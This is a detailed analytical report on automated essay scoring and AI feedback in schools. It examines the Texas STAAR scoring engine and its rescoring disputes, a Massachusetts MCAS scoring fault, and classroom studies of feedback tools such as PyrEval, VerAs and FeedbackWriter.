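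Texas first trained the engine on field tests from 2022 and 2023. The 2024 tests ran from 7 to 19 April, and a few days later Cambium retrained the models on responses from the random sample that already had human scores. The retrained engine then rescored everything. Retraining adjusted the engine to how students wrote and how raters scored that year, but if the raters had become stricter, the engine's scores would have become stricter too.

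People gave the final score to 28.2% of the 9.69 million responses, and the engine gave it to the rest. Only about 10% of all responses went to people at random, though news reports often describe the process as people checking a quarter of the scores. Nearly all the other responses that people scored went to them because the engine had trouble with them, so those responses can't be used to judge its usual accuracy.

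### Zeros that nobody reads

The system gave automatic zeros to about 10% of all essays (some 320,000) and nearly 16% of grade 3 essays. It sets these essays aside before drawing the random sample that people score, so the technical report has no human scores to test the rules for assigning zeros against.

Most of these zeros are probably right, since an essay of eight words can hardly develop an idea. The zeros for copying, which went to 3.9% of essays, about 126,000, are less certain. Human raters use their code for copied work only when a response has no original writing. The machine can give a 0 to an essay that is one-fifth the student's own writing without anyone reading that fifth. A rater might well have given it a 0 too, and scoring a few hundred such essays by hand would show how often raters agree with the machine.

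Some codes do send essays to people. Experts gave a 0 to between 97% and 100% of the responses flagged for too many unfamiliar words, so the agency is considering no longer sending these to people. But in grade 3, 3% of 1,868 such essays earned points for Ideas, so an automatic 0 would have taken points from about 56 children. Results varied far more for essays flagged for unusual scores. Experts gave a 0 for Ideas to 48% of them in grade 6 but only 8% in grade 3.

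### Agreement on essays

The random sample of about 30,000 to 42,000 essays per grade is the best test of the engine. The table gives the range across the eight grades.

| | Ideas | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between two raters, single scores | 0.73–0.84 | 0.67–0.78 |
| QWK between one model and one rater, single scores | 0.76–0.87 | 0.67–0.81 |
| QWK between engine and raters, summed scores | 0.86–0.92 | 0.81–0.88 |
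| Engine and raters give the same summed score | 49–59% | 54–61% |
| Summed scores differ by two points or more | 7–13% | 7–12% |

The third row has the figures that Texas uses to judge the engine, and all of them pass the testing industry's 0.70 threshold easily. Adding two raters' scores cancels some of their error, as averaging does, so these figures are higher than those for single scores. On the grade 7 Ideas scores, the two raters had a QWK of 0.79 with each other, and the first model had 0.82 with the first rater. If QWK behaves like a correlation here, comparing the same model with the sum of two raters should give about

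0.82 × √(2 / (1 + 0.79)) = 0.87

The published figure is 0.90, and the remaining gain probably comes from combining the two models, whose errors also partly cancel.

A threshold of 0.70 is therefore lenient for summed scores. A more informative comparison is how well a second pair of raters would have agreed with the first. Texas did not collect scores from a second pair, but the formula for the reliability of two averaged ratings gives an estimate of 2 × 0.79 / (1 + 0.79) = 0.88 for grade 7 Ideas, just under the engine's 0.90. Across all eight grades and both dimensions, the engine is about level with this estimate or slightly above it. The engine's figures are a little inflated because some of the random sample was used to train it. Still, it seems to have agreed with a pair of trained raters about as well as another pair would have.

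On the essays in the random sample, the spread of the engine's scores was also 92% to 103% of the raters', so the engine avoided the compression that affects language models working from a rubric alone.

Individual scores were still imprecise. On a seven-level scale, the engine and the raters gave the same Ideas score to only about half the essays, and they differed by at least two points on roughly one in ten.

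On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87% of the time, and two raters matched each other 85% of the time. The exception was a reading question in English II, where the engine's agreement rate was 4.6 percentage points below the raters', just within the state's limit of 5.25 points. On the smaller set of answers that Cambium had kept out of training, it was 7.1 points below, which exceeded the limit.

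### Retraining on the easier answers

Cambium explains in a footnote that the two human raters had agreed on most of the answers available for retraining. This inflated the human-human agreement for that set, so for short answers Cambium used the figures from the full random sample instead.

The footnote gives no reason, but the likely one is that an answer the raters disagree on must wait for an expert, and Cambium retrained the engine within days, on the answers that already had final scores. The essay figures fit this explanation. For grade 4 Ideas, the raters gave the same score to 61% of the held-out essays and 60% of the full random sample, but their QWK was 0.82 on the held-out essays and 0.73 on the full sample. Large gaps between raters weigh heavily in QWK, and an expert has to settle them, so the missing essays must be mainly those the raters scored far apart.

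An engine trained this way gets cleaner labels but few of the essays that people find hardest to score. The confidence model was trained on the same pool, so its cut-off for the lowest 10% came from easier responses than those it later sorted. This may be why it flagged more responses than planned. The original and retrained engines were each set to flag their least confident 10%, so together they should have flagged between 10% and 20%. In grade 7 they sent 24% of essays to people for low confidence, and the average across all questions was about 16%.

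Cambium itself recommends getting human scores back sooner. The retraining set for the English II essay had only 2,515 essays, 6% of that question's random sample.

### What low-confidence routing gained

On the responses that it flagged as doubtful, the engine did much worse:

| | Random sample | Low-confidence responses |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: two raters agree | 85% | 79% |
| Short answers: engine matches the human score | 87% | 73% |
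| Essays, Ideas: engine matches the summed score | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Essays, Ideas: QWK | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Essays, Conventions: QWK | 0.81–0.88 | 0.38–0.67 |

Human raters also agreed with each other less often on the flagged responses. But on short answers their agreement fell by only 6 points, while the engine's fell by about 15, so replacing its scores with human ones was worthwhile. The engine's scores on the flagged essays were also less spread out. It gave full marks for Conventions to 5% of the flagged English II essays, compared with 22% for human raters.

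Sending the flagged essays to people only slightly improved agreement on the essays left to the engine. Based on the published averages, the engine matched the raters' Ideas score on about 54% of all ordinary essays and 38% of the flagged ones. About a fifth of ordinary essays outside the random sample were flagged, so the engine would have matched on roughly 58% of the essays left to it. The same calculation suggests that about 8% of those essays, or around 150,000 in one spring, got an Ideas score two or more points away from what a pair of raters would have given.

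### Results for groups of students

Cambium compared the engine with human raters separately for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White students, for students from low-income families, and for emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Across these groups, essay QWK was 0.87 to 0.89 for Ideas and 0.82 to 0.84 for Conventions. The average gap between machine and human scores was at most 0.04 standard deviations on essays and 0.05 on short answers for every group. The engine failed the state's criteria only for boys and for emergent bilingual students, both on the same English II reading question, where its exact agreement was too far below the raters'.

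On two essay questions, one for grade 3 and one for English I, the engine scored White students slightly lower on Conventions than the human raters did, by 0.15 and 0.13 standard deviations. The gaps for emergent bilingual students were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.04. If anything, this runs against the usual worry that engines score second-language writers too low.

These results are reassuring about large average biases, but like any comparison with human scores, they would miss a bias that the raters share. They also compare whole groups, whereas the differences between first languages in the TOEFL essays appeared among students with the same human score.

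### The complaint about zeros

In 2024, superintendents across Texas complained that far more students were getting zeros on their written answers (NBC DFW, *Superintendents question automated grading system*). The Texas Education Agency blamed the new rubric, not the automated scoring engine. The essay task had also changed. Fourth graders in 2021 could write about the best teacher they knew, but students now read a passage and respond to it (KERA News, 2024).

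In spring 2024, people and the engine scored the same essays, so their scores can be compared directly. The table shows the percentage of essays in the random sample that got a 0 for Ideas.

| | Gr. 3 | Gr. 4 | Gr. 5 | Gr. 6 | Gr. 7 | Gr. 8 | Eng. I | Eng. II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 27 | 24 | 47 | 33 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Engine | 26 | 18 | 38 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 28 | 21 |

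The engine gave fewer zeros than the human raters in every grade. Trained raters using this rubric gave almost half of the fifth graders' essays a zero for Ideas, so the rubric and the task explain the zeros better than the engine does. The table leaves out automatic zeros and the December 2023 round, the first that the engine scored. The agency says many students in that round were retaking the test.

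### The rescoring dispute

In Texas, a district or parent can ask for a person to rescore a written answer for a $50 fee, which the Texas Education Agency waives if the score changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the agency's counts for the reading tests. The number of scores raised in 2025 is from *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025), a reprint of a Dallas Morning News article.

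| Spring | Rescoring requests | Scores raised | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | about 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

The growth since 2024 may look steeper than it was. Dallas alone said it sent in more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the state's total, so the two counts evidently use different units. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to superintendents hearing from one another and the press that they could ask.

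The districts see the raised scores as evidence that the first scores were unreliable. Rescoring raised scores on 43% of Dallas's requests in 2024, 35% in 2025 and 34% in 2026. Alpine, a district of about 900 students, submitted 79 tests in 2025, and 37% received higher scores. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 rescored tests went up, and seven students moved from failing English to passing, which kept some of them out of remedial classes. Rescoring also matters to schools because STAAR results count toward the state's A–F ratings, and years of low ratings can lead to a state takeover. In 2026, rescoring helped five Dallas campuses gain a letter grade, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's reporting.

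The Texas Education Agency says that less than 0.5% of open-ended reading responses had their scores changed, that scores given by human scorers also change on review, and that districts mostly submit tests whose scores have a good chance of going up. Scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay results. The Austin Chronicle reported that Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023, when it had about 15,000, and saved about $9.8 million.

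Some school districts sued Texas in 2024, partly over automated scoring, and a Texas court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the machine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

### What the raised scores can show

Of the answers whose scores went up on rescoring in 2026, the machine had first scored 58% and people 42%. Those figures need to be compared with the share of all answers that each scored. In spring 2024, the machine gave about 72% of final scores, or about 68% for essays if automatic zeros are excluded. If districts had requested rescoring for a cross-section of essays like those, scores first given by people would have gone up at a higher rate than the machine's.

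But the answers that districts sent for rescoring were not a representative sample. The published counts identify the first scorer only for scores that went up, so they don't show how many of the 64,489 requests were for machine-scored answers. If that share was above 58%, the machine's scores went up at a lower rate than the human ones, and below 58% the reverse was true. For instance, if 40,000 requests were for machine-scored answers, 19% of the machine's scores and 23% of the human scores went up. Even if the share were known, the comparison would be rough, because the answers that people score first include those that are hardest for the engine to score.

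The agency also does not lower a score on review, so disagreement between scorers can only push scores up. Suppose an engine and a second set of raters disagree on 42% of essays, the rough estimate for Ideas above, and each is equally likely to give the higher score. If the raters rescored a random batch of essays and could only raise the scores, about 21% would go up. That is also the overall rate for 2026. The match is partly a coincidence, because districts chose which tests to send, presumably picking promising ones, and the requests included short answers, which change less often. Still, ordinary disagreement between scorers would raise about one score in five, even with no fault in the engine.

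The same reasoning weakens the agency's figure of 0.5%, which counts only successful challenges, when nobody challenged most of the scores. If raters had read all the essays that the engine scored alone in spring 2024, they would probably have given a different Ideas score to about 800,000 of them. Not all of these differences would be machine errors, because a second pair of raters would have differed from the first on a similar share. Michelle Rinehart, Alpine's superintendent, objects that the state treats scores as definitive in its school ratings. The technical report supports her objection, whether people or machines do the scoring.

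The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement between scorers. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of 10. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. In spring 2024, the engine and the raters differed by two or more points on only 7% to 8% of third-grade essays for either dimension. Careful selection by teachers could explain some of the increase, but jumps of four or more points on so many tests suggest a fault with that question or its scoring. It is unclear whether the engine or people gave the original scores, and the agency has not publicly clarified this.

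Texas has since made some rescoring automatic. The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, essays are rescored when a student's raw score is within one point of the next performance level. State law will require this from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Free rescoring is fairer to families who would not risk the $50 fee, and it directs human time to the scores with the largest consequences. But students one point above the boundary, some of whom are there by luck, do not get a second reading. If the automatic reviews also cannot lower a score, more students will pass even if the engine's errors are balanced between too high and too low.

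In a larger correction in September 2026, experts gave about 27,200 students extra credit for brief typed answers, such as a single word, the Texas Tribune reported. The correction did not involve the scoring engine. It followed an annual review of answers that did not fit the original scoring rules. For example, a student who wrote "ferst" for "first" might get the point.

### The Massachusetts error

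In 2025, a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the MCAS, the Massachusetts state test, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores did not fit the students' essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

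The district was still in the period when schools can dispute preliminary results. Cognia, the state's testing contractor, found and rescored the affected essays, and the state resolved the problem by early August. State officials said the fault had affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across those districts is nearly ten per district, so the average must count something else. The nature of the fault is not public.

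Massachusetts already had people checking the machine's scores. According to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the machine gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people also score 10% of them. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay.

### What a 10% check can catch

A 10% random sample is very good at detecting a shift that affects a whole question. In Texas, the random sample for each essay question had at least 29,000 essays, enough to estimate the rate of exact agreement to within about 0.6 percentage points. If an engine became noticeably harsher or its agreement fell by two percentage points, daily monitoring would probably reveal it, and the engine could then rescore every student's essay.

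The same sample is a poor way to find a fault that affects one essay in 500. If the Massachusetts fault struck at random before the human check, about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays would have been among the 75,000 that people also read. But at the Texas rate of about 55% exact agreement, machine and human scores would have differed on some 34,000 of the 75,000 without any fault, so the 140 would have been hard to notice. Even if each affected essay had lost three points, the state's average would have fallen by only about 0.006 points.

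The check also protects only the students whose essays are sampled. Any one misscored essay has a 90% chance of going unread. If a fault affects ten essays in a district, the chance that none of them is in the sample is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The Lowell teacher knew the students' writing and could therefore see that a particular score was absurd. Teachers can provide this safeguard only if schools get the essays along with the scores while there is still time to object.

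Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not yet be enough for high-stakes results. Reading more essays would help, and so would investigating large gaps between human and machine scores on the essays people already read. A typical mismatch is one point, and a gap between 0 and 6 should be very rare. If a supervisor had been required to investigate every gap of four points or more within a day or two, a handful of the 140 essays could have revealed the fault. Where a person scores every essay, as in grade 10, the same rule would also identify the individual students affected.

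## When do scoring errors spoil feedback to students?

In a final mark, a point too many on one dimension can make up for a point too few on another, but students act on course feedback one dimension at a time. A student wrongly told that their report doesn't discuss experimental error will work on that, even if the feedback is too generous elsewhere. Errors don't average out across the class either, because each student reads only their own comments. Wrong comments are also hard for students to notice, since comments matter most on material they haven't mastered yet.

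A wrong comment on a draft does less damage than a wrong score on a state test. It may waste a student's evening, but it doesn't put anyone in a remedial class, and a teacher can correct it the next day. The harm still depends on how many comments are wrong and whether anyone notices the errors.

### Wrong messages in a class of 30

VerAs, the lab-report grader, first decides whether a report deserves any credit on each dimension. On the Newton's law reports, Atil and colleagues found that these yes-or-no decisions were right 81% of the time, averaged over eight dimensions. They did not send the decisions to students, but if a tool turned each one into a message, either "you have covered this" or "this is missing", the average report would get 8 × 0.19 = 1.52 wrong messages. In a class of 30, about 46 of the 240 messages would be wrong, and a teacher would have to check all 240 to find them.

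If the errors were independent, the chance of a report having none would be 0.81⁸, or 19%, so five or six students in the class would get entirely correct feedback. If the errors were concentrated in a few confusing reports, more students would get entirely correct feedback, but at most 61%, because the decision on dimension 6, the equation for more than one force, was wrong for 39% of reports.

PyrEval, a tool that looks for main ideas in middle-school essays about roller coasters, sent its decisions to students. It was right about 75% of the time on six ideas, so each essay received about 1.5 wrong messages on average. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues counted the errors in 117 essays and found at most one in 58 essays, two in 45, and more than two in 14. If errors were independent, the counts would have been about 64, 34 and 19, so independence is a fair approximation for this tool.

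### Missed ideas and false credit

A feedback tool can miss an idea in the student's writing and prompt the student to add it, or credit an idea that isn't there and indicate that the student has included it. Two tools with similar accuracy can make these errors in very different proportions. The figures below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| | VerAs, Newton reports | PyrEval, classroom essays |
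|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 848 | 720 |
| Missed ideas | about 145 | 45 |
| False credit | about 13 | 139 |
| "Missing" messages that were right | about 50% | 70% |
| "Covered" messages that were right | about 98% | 76% |

A student could trust almost all of VerAs's "covered" messages, but only about half of its "missing" messages would be right. PyrEval erred in the other direction, giving false credit three times as often as it missed an idea, and about a quarter of its "covered" messages were wrong.

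A "missing" message also becomes less reliable as students improve their drafts. PyrEval's "missing" messages were right 77% of the time on first drafts but only 55% of the time on revised drafts. The number of false alarms hardly changed (24 and then 21), but students had filled many of the real gaps, so the number of correct "missing" messages fell from 81 to 26. With only 47 such messages on the revised drafts, the true figure for those drafts could be anywhere from about 41% to 69%. Still, any tool with a steady rate of false alarms should show a similar decline as drafts improve.

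Teachers should usually prefer missed ideas to false credit when the idea matters for later lessons and students have time to revise. A student wrongly told that an idea is missing can check the essay and find it. False credit gives the student no reason to check, so a misunderstanding about energy could last until the exam. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues add, from talking with teachers and students, that a wrong "missing" message can be useful, because PyrEval often misses ideas that students have stated vaguely and the message can prompt a clearer sentence. They did not measure this effect.

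The preference reverses if the point is minor or if students are already discouraged. Too many false alarms also teach students to ignore the tool. Half of VerAs's "missing" messages are wrong, which would probably make them too unreliable for any class.

Developers can trade false credit for missed ideas, or the reverse, by changing the probability threshold at which a tool gives credit. Suppose a tool estimates a probability p that an idea is present, and a teacher thinks false credit does three times as much harm as a missed idea. The expected harm is then 3 × (1 − p) from giving credit and p from withholding it, so the tool should give credit only when p is above 0.75. VerAs uses 0.5. The calculation works only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate, which the confidence values of language models often are not.

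### Do students improve?

The early classroom studies of PyrEval had no comparison group. In *Examining the Effect of Automated Assessments and Feedback* (Puntambekar, Dey and colleagues, 2023), 264 eighth-graders wrote an essay about their roller-coaster design, did more experiments, wrote a second essay, and then revised it. They got feedback after each of the two essays. For the 228 students who finished all three versions, the average number of ideas that PyrEval detected rose from 3.68 to 4.77 to 5.05, out of 15.

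The first rise includes the effect of the extra experiments. The second, 0.28 of an idea, is closer to the effect of feedback alone, though students may improve an essay by revising it without any feedback. PyrEval also counted the ideas. It had trouble with ideas spread over several sentences and with sentences of more than 25 words, so a student could raise the count by writing shorter sentences.

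The figures from Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues suggest that most of this kind of improvement is real. In their sample of 60 students, PyrEval found an average of 4.3 of the six ideas in the first drafts and 5.2 in the revisions. The raters' corrections imply averages of 3.5 and 4.4. PyrEval therefore overstated how many ideas the essays contained but measured the gain about right. However, the raters were checking PyrEval's results and may have been biased towards them.

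Many students did nothing with the feedback. In *Revisions in Scientific Explanations Using Automated Feedback*, Cang, Gnesdilow and Puntambekar followed 241 students in three teachers' classes. Only 87 revised their essays, and 63% of those used the feedback, or about 55 students (23% of the total). Among those who revised, 57% added content similar to what they had already written, 40% made surface changes such as correcting spelling, and 26% added a new idea. Students who used the feedback were more likely to add similar content. This could be because the feedback sometimes wrongly told them that an idea was missing, but they may also have found it easier to repeat themselves than to rethink.

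Some systems check whether students acted on earlier feedback. *eRevise+RF* (2025) describes a school writing tool that does this by comparing drafts and then chooses among ten levels of feedback on the revision. This could help the many students who revise superficially. But if the earlier feedback was wrong, a student who sensibly ignored it could get feedback saying the revision was unsuccessful.

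The strongest evidence comes from *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at the University of Michigan in which students saw only feedback that a person had approved. In the trial, 354 economics students wrote a draft and a revision for each of two assignments, and eleven teaching assistants gave the feedback. For one assignment, each assistant used FeedbackWriter, a system in which the language model GPT-4o found the relevant sentences for each rubric item, judged whether the student had met it, and suggested a comment. For the other assignment, the same assistant worked without the suggestions. The order of the two conditions was random.

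Students whose assistants had the suggestions wrote better revisions. Their scores rose from 47% to 69% of the rubric, compared with 50% to 67% for the others. After adjusting for the first draft, the difference was about 5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation. The assistants also wrote more feedback with the suggestions, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157, so part of the benefit may come from the extra feedback.

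GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same rubric procedure that had produced the suggestions. If the model misread a rubric item, its suggestions could push students towards the misreading and its scores could then reward them for it. Lu and colleagues checked the scoring against an expert on 60 essays, and the two agreed on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements. That is good agreement, but it leaves room for some errors of this kind.

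The trial found no gain in learning. After handing in the revision, students could take an optional quiz on the economics. Those in the FeedbackWriter condition averaged 59% and the rest 56%, but more of the FeedbackWriter quizzes came from the first assignment, where scores were much higher. That alone would produce a gap of about three points. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice on any single concept. A student can also improve an essay by following good advice without being able to do the same unaided.

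### What happens when the feedback is wrong?

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, planted errors in AI feedback to see how students would respond. University students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions. Four were sound, and four had flaws that language models are known for: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and a structure that doesn't suit a proposal. All students saw an on-screen warning that AI content can include mistakes.

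The main comparison involved 129 students. Half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other half also had to write a short reason.

| | Click only | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Having to give a reason made students more likely to reject the bad advice but no more likely to reject the good advice. Tao and colleagues caution that the acceptance rates are not estimates of ordinary behaviour, because half of the suggestions were bad, far more than a real tool would produce. The study also didn't check whether the revised proposals were better.

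Even so, the results give little reason to expect students to catch errors themselves. The on-screen warning was not enough. Students who accepted everything with a click took a median of 53 seconds to decide on all eight suggestions, compared with 120 seconds for the rest. Some students rejected bad advice for the wrong reason. Of those who turned down the invented theory, 18 objected only that it contradicted or didn't suit their argument, and just 14 questioned whether it was true. Tao and colleagues worry that written reasons mostly help students who already know the subject, which could widen the gap between students.

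Students could also see these errors, since each flawed suggestion appeared on the screen for them to accept or reject. When a system gives false credit, there is nothing to reject, so students probably notice the error even less often, though none of these studies measured that.

Students' opinions of feedback are a weak guide to its accuracy. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, collected 2,988 judgements by 283 Estonian students on feedback from an AI tool of their choice. The students found the feedback unhelpful about a tenth of the time, and more often towards the end of the semester. In *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), students complained that AI comments could be irrelevant, generic or too long. Students make such complaints when a comment looks wrong to them, so they would not complain about feedback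 that praised them for an idea missing from their essay.

Teachers do better, but they don't catch every error. In the Michigan trial, the assistants' final judgements differed from the model's on 11.3% of rubric items, while the expert disagreed with the model on 15.4% in the separate check. If every change the assistants made was a correction, about 4 judgements in 100 would still be wrong, or more than one per essay on a rubric of 35 items. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of essays and the expert can be wrong too. Using the suggestions also saved the assistants no time, probably because checking them properly takes so long. A school that buys a feedback tool to cut teachers' workload may not want them to spend that time.

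A teacher who sees only a summary is less likely to notice scoring errors. In *AI-Human Partnership to Help Students Write Science Explanations* (Puntambekar, Gnesdilow and colleagues), a teacher with 96 students got a chart of the ideas that PyrEval had found in each class. She used it to tell students that total energy and the relation between potential and kinetic energy most needed work. On the essays that Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues checked, PyrEval was right only 72% and 59% of the time on those two ideas. The teacher may well have been right about her students, but she couldn't tell from the chart whether they had missed the ideas or PyrEval had misscored them.

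### The weakest writers

False credit falls mostly on weak essays, because only an essay with gaps can receive it. On the classroom essays, PyrEval credited 90.5% of the ideas that were present and 56.5% of those that were missing. Assume those rates hold for strong and weak essays alike. A student who has explained one idea out of six would then get credit for

1 × 0.905 + 5 × 0.565 = 3.7 ideas

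and a student who has explained five would get credit for 5.1. The real gap of four ideas shrinks to 1.4. The weaker student has five things to fix and reads about only two or three of them.

Score compression can distort both the advice students get and the overall marks that language models give them. In the university study by Corsi and colleagues, work that people had marked below 50 got an average of 11.6 marks too many. Human marking error probably explains only part of that gap. A student whose essay deserves 45 might see a 57 and conclude that the work is a comfortable lower second, when it is really a Third.

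Compression can also hide a student's progress. In Corsi and colleagues' study, a 10-mark difference between two students' assignments became a difference of 2.5 to 3 marks in the models' scores. If the same holds for successive drafts by one student, which the study did not test, a student who improves an essay from 45 to 55 will see the mark rise by about three. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that schools using a language model to score practice essays should be wary of showing students the scores.

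### Checks for schools

The most useful check is to test each criterion separately on the school's own students, because overall accuracy can hide large differences between criteria. In the Czech study by Kafle and colleagues, one small model matched the instructors on 97% of reports for one criterion and 69% for two others.

PyrEval shows why the test has to use local work. Its checklist included a column called "My Confidence", which rated the tool's accuracy on each idea as high, medium or low. The ratings came from the 39 essays used to choose and tune the model. Accuracy on the 120 classroom essays was quite different:

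| Idea | Confidence shown | Accuracy, 39 tuning essays | Accuracy, 120 classroom essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and potential energy | Medium | 77% | 63% |
| Potential and kinetic energy | High | 82% | 59% |
| Total energy | Low | 69% | 72% |
| Conservation of energy | High | 90% | 89% |
| Initial drop and hill height | Medium | 72% | 87% |
| Mass and energy | High | 85% | 77% |

The idea with the lowest accuracy in class was labelled "high", and the one labelled "low" was more reliable than two of the others. A student who relied on the labels would have trusted some of the least accurate messages.

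In *NLP-Enabled Automated Feedback about Science Writing*, Kim, Puntambekar and colleagues gave 337 eighth-graders labels of this kind. The number of ideas PyrEval detected rose from 4.35 to 5.10 out of six after revision, with similar gains for students who knew little physics and those who knew more. Changes on the ideas with high and medium labels predicted overall improvement, but changes on the low-label idea didn't. Some of that relation is automatic, because the overall score is the sum of the idea scores. The study had no group without labels, so it can't show that the labels helped.

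A school should check "covered" and "missing" messages separately, because the reliability of one type is a poor guide to the reliability of the other. Thirty messages of each type for each dimension would be a reasonable start. If 27 of 30 are right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. A sample this size can identify a very unreliable dimension but can't confirm a reliable one. The teacher should judge each essay before seeing the tool's answer, to avoid being influenced by it.

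If the tool scores a dimension too inaccurately, the school can leave it out of the feedback. On the Newton's law reports, dropping the two least accurate dimensions (4 and 6) would cut the wrong messages in a class of 30 from about 45 to about 25. If errors were independent across dimensions, the share of reports with no errors would rise from 18% to 39%. The tool should state that it hasn't assessed those dimensions, because students may take silence as approval. Sometimes it makes sense to drop only one kind of message. VerAs was nearly always right when it gave credit, so a tool like it could keep the praise and replace "this is missing" with a question. Kim and colleagues did something similar with PyrEval, using a question mark in the checklist to tell students to find out whether they had left out the idea or the tool had overlooked it.

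Accurate messages can also be unhelpful, for instance if a third-grader gets a comment on every comma. According to the NCME announcement, Pearson is adding a second stage to its error-highlighting tool, Navvy, to predict which errors a teacher would flag at a given grade.

Showing the sentence behind each judgement makes errors easier to find. FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences that the model picked out for a rubric item, and the assistant can move the highlight or reverse the judgement with a click. Highlights are most useful against false credit, because a reader can see that the sentence doesn't express the idea. They help less when the model misses an idea, because the tool may have only the nearest match to show. Lu and colleagues tested the whole system, so their trial didn't measure how much the highlighting contributed. A highlighted sentence may also be only part of the basis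 for a judgement. VerAs, for example, gives its grader three sentences and the full report.

Students should be able to contest a judgement, and they may need practice at it. In the five classes taught by the teacher with 96 students, small groups spent two lessons on three anonymous essays from the previous year, working out where PyrEval was right, where it was wrong and how the writer could have been clearer. The students then revised their own essays, and the average number of ideas detected rose from 4.25 to 4.99 out of six. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the practice. Asking students to write a reason for each decision, as Tao and colleagues did, takes less time and has better evidence behind it, although some students will just repeat a cursory reason such as "not really necessary".

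Students will challenge a "missing" message far more often than a compliment, so contesting, like the Texas rescoring requests, will mostly miss false credit. The teacher therefore needs to look for it by reading a few randomly chosen "covered" messages from each assignment. At PyrEval's error rate, about five in a sample of 20 would be wrong.
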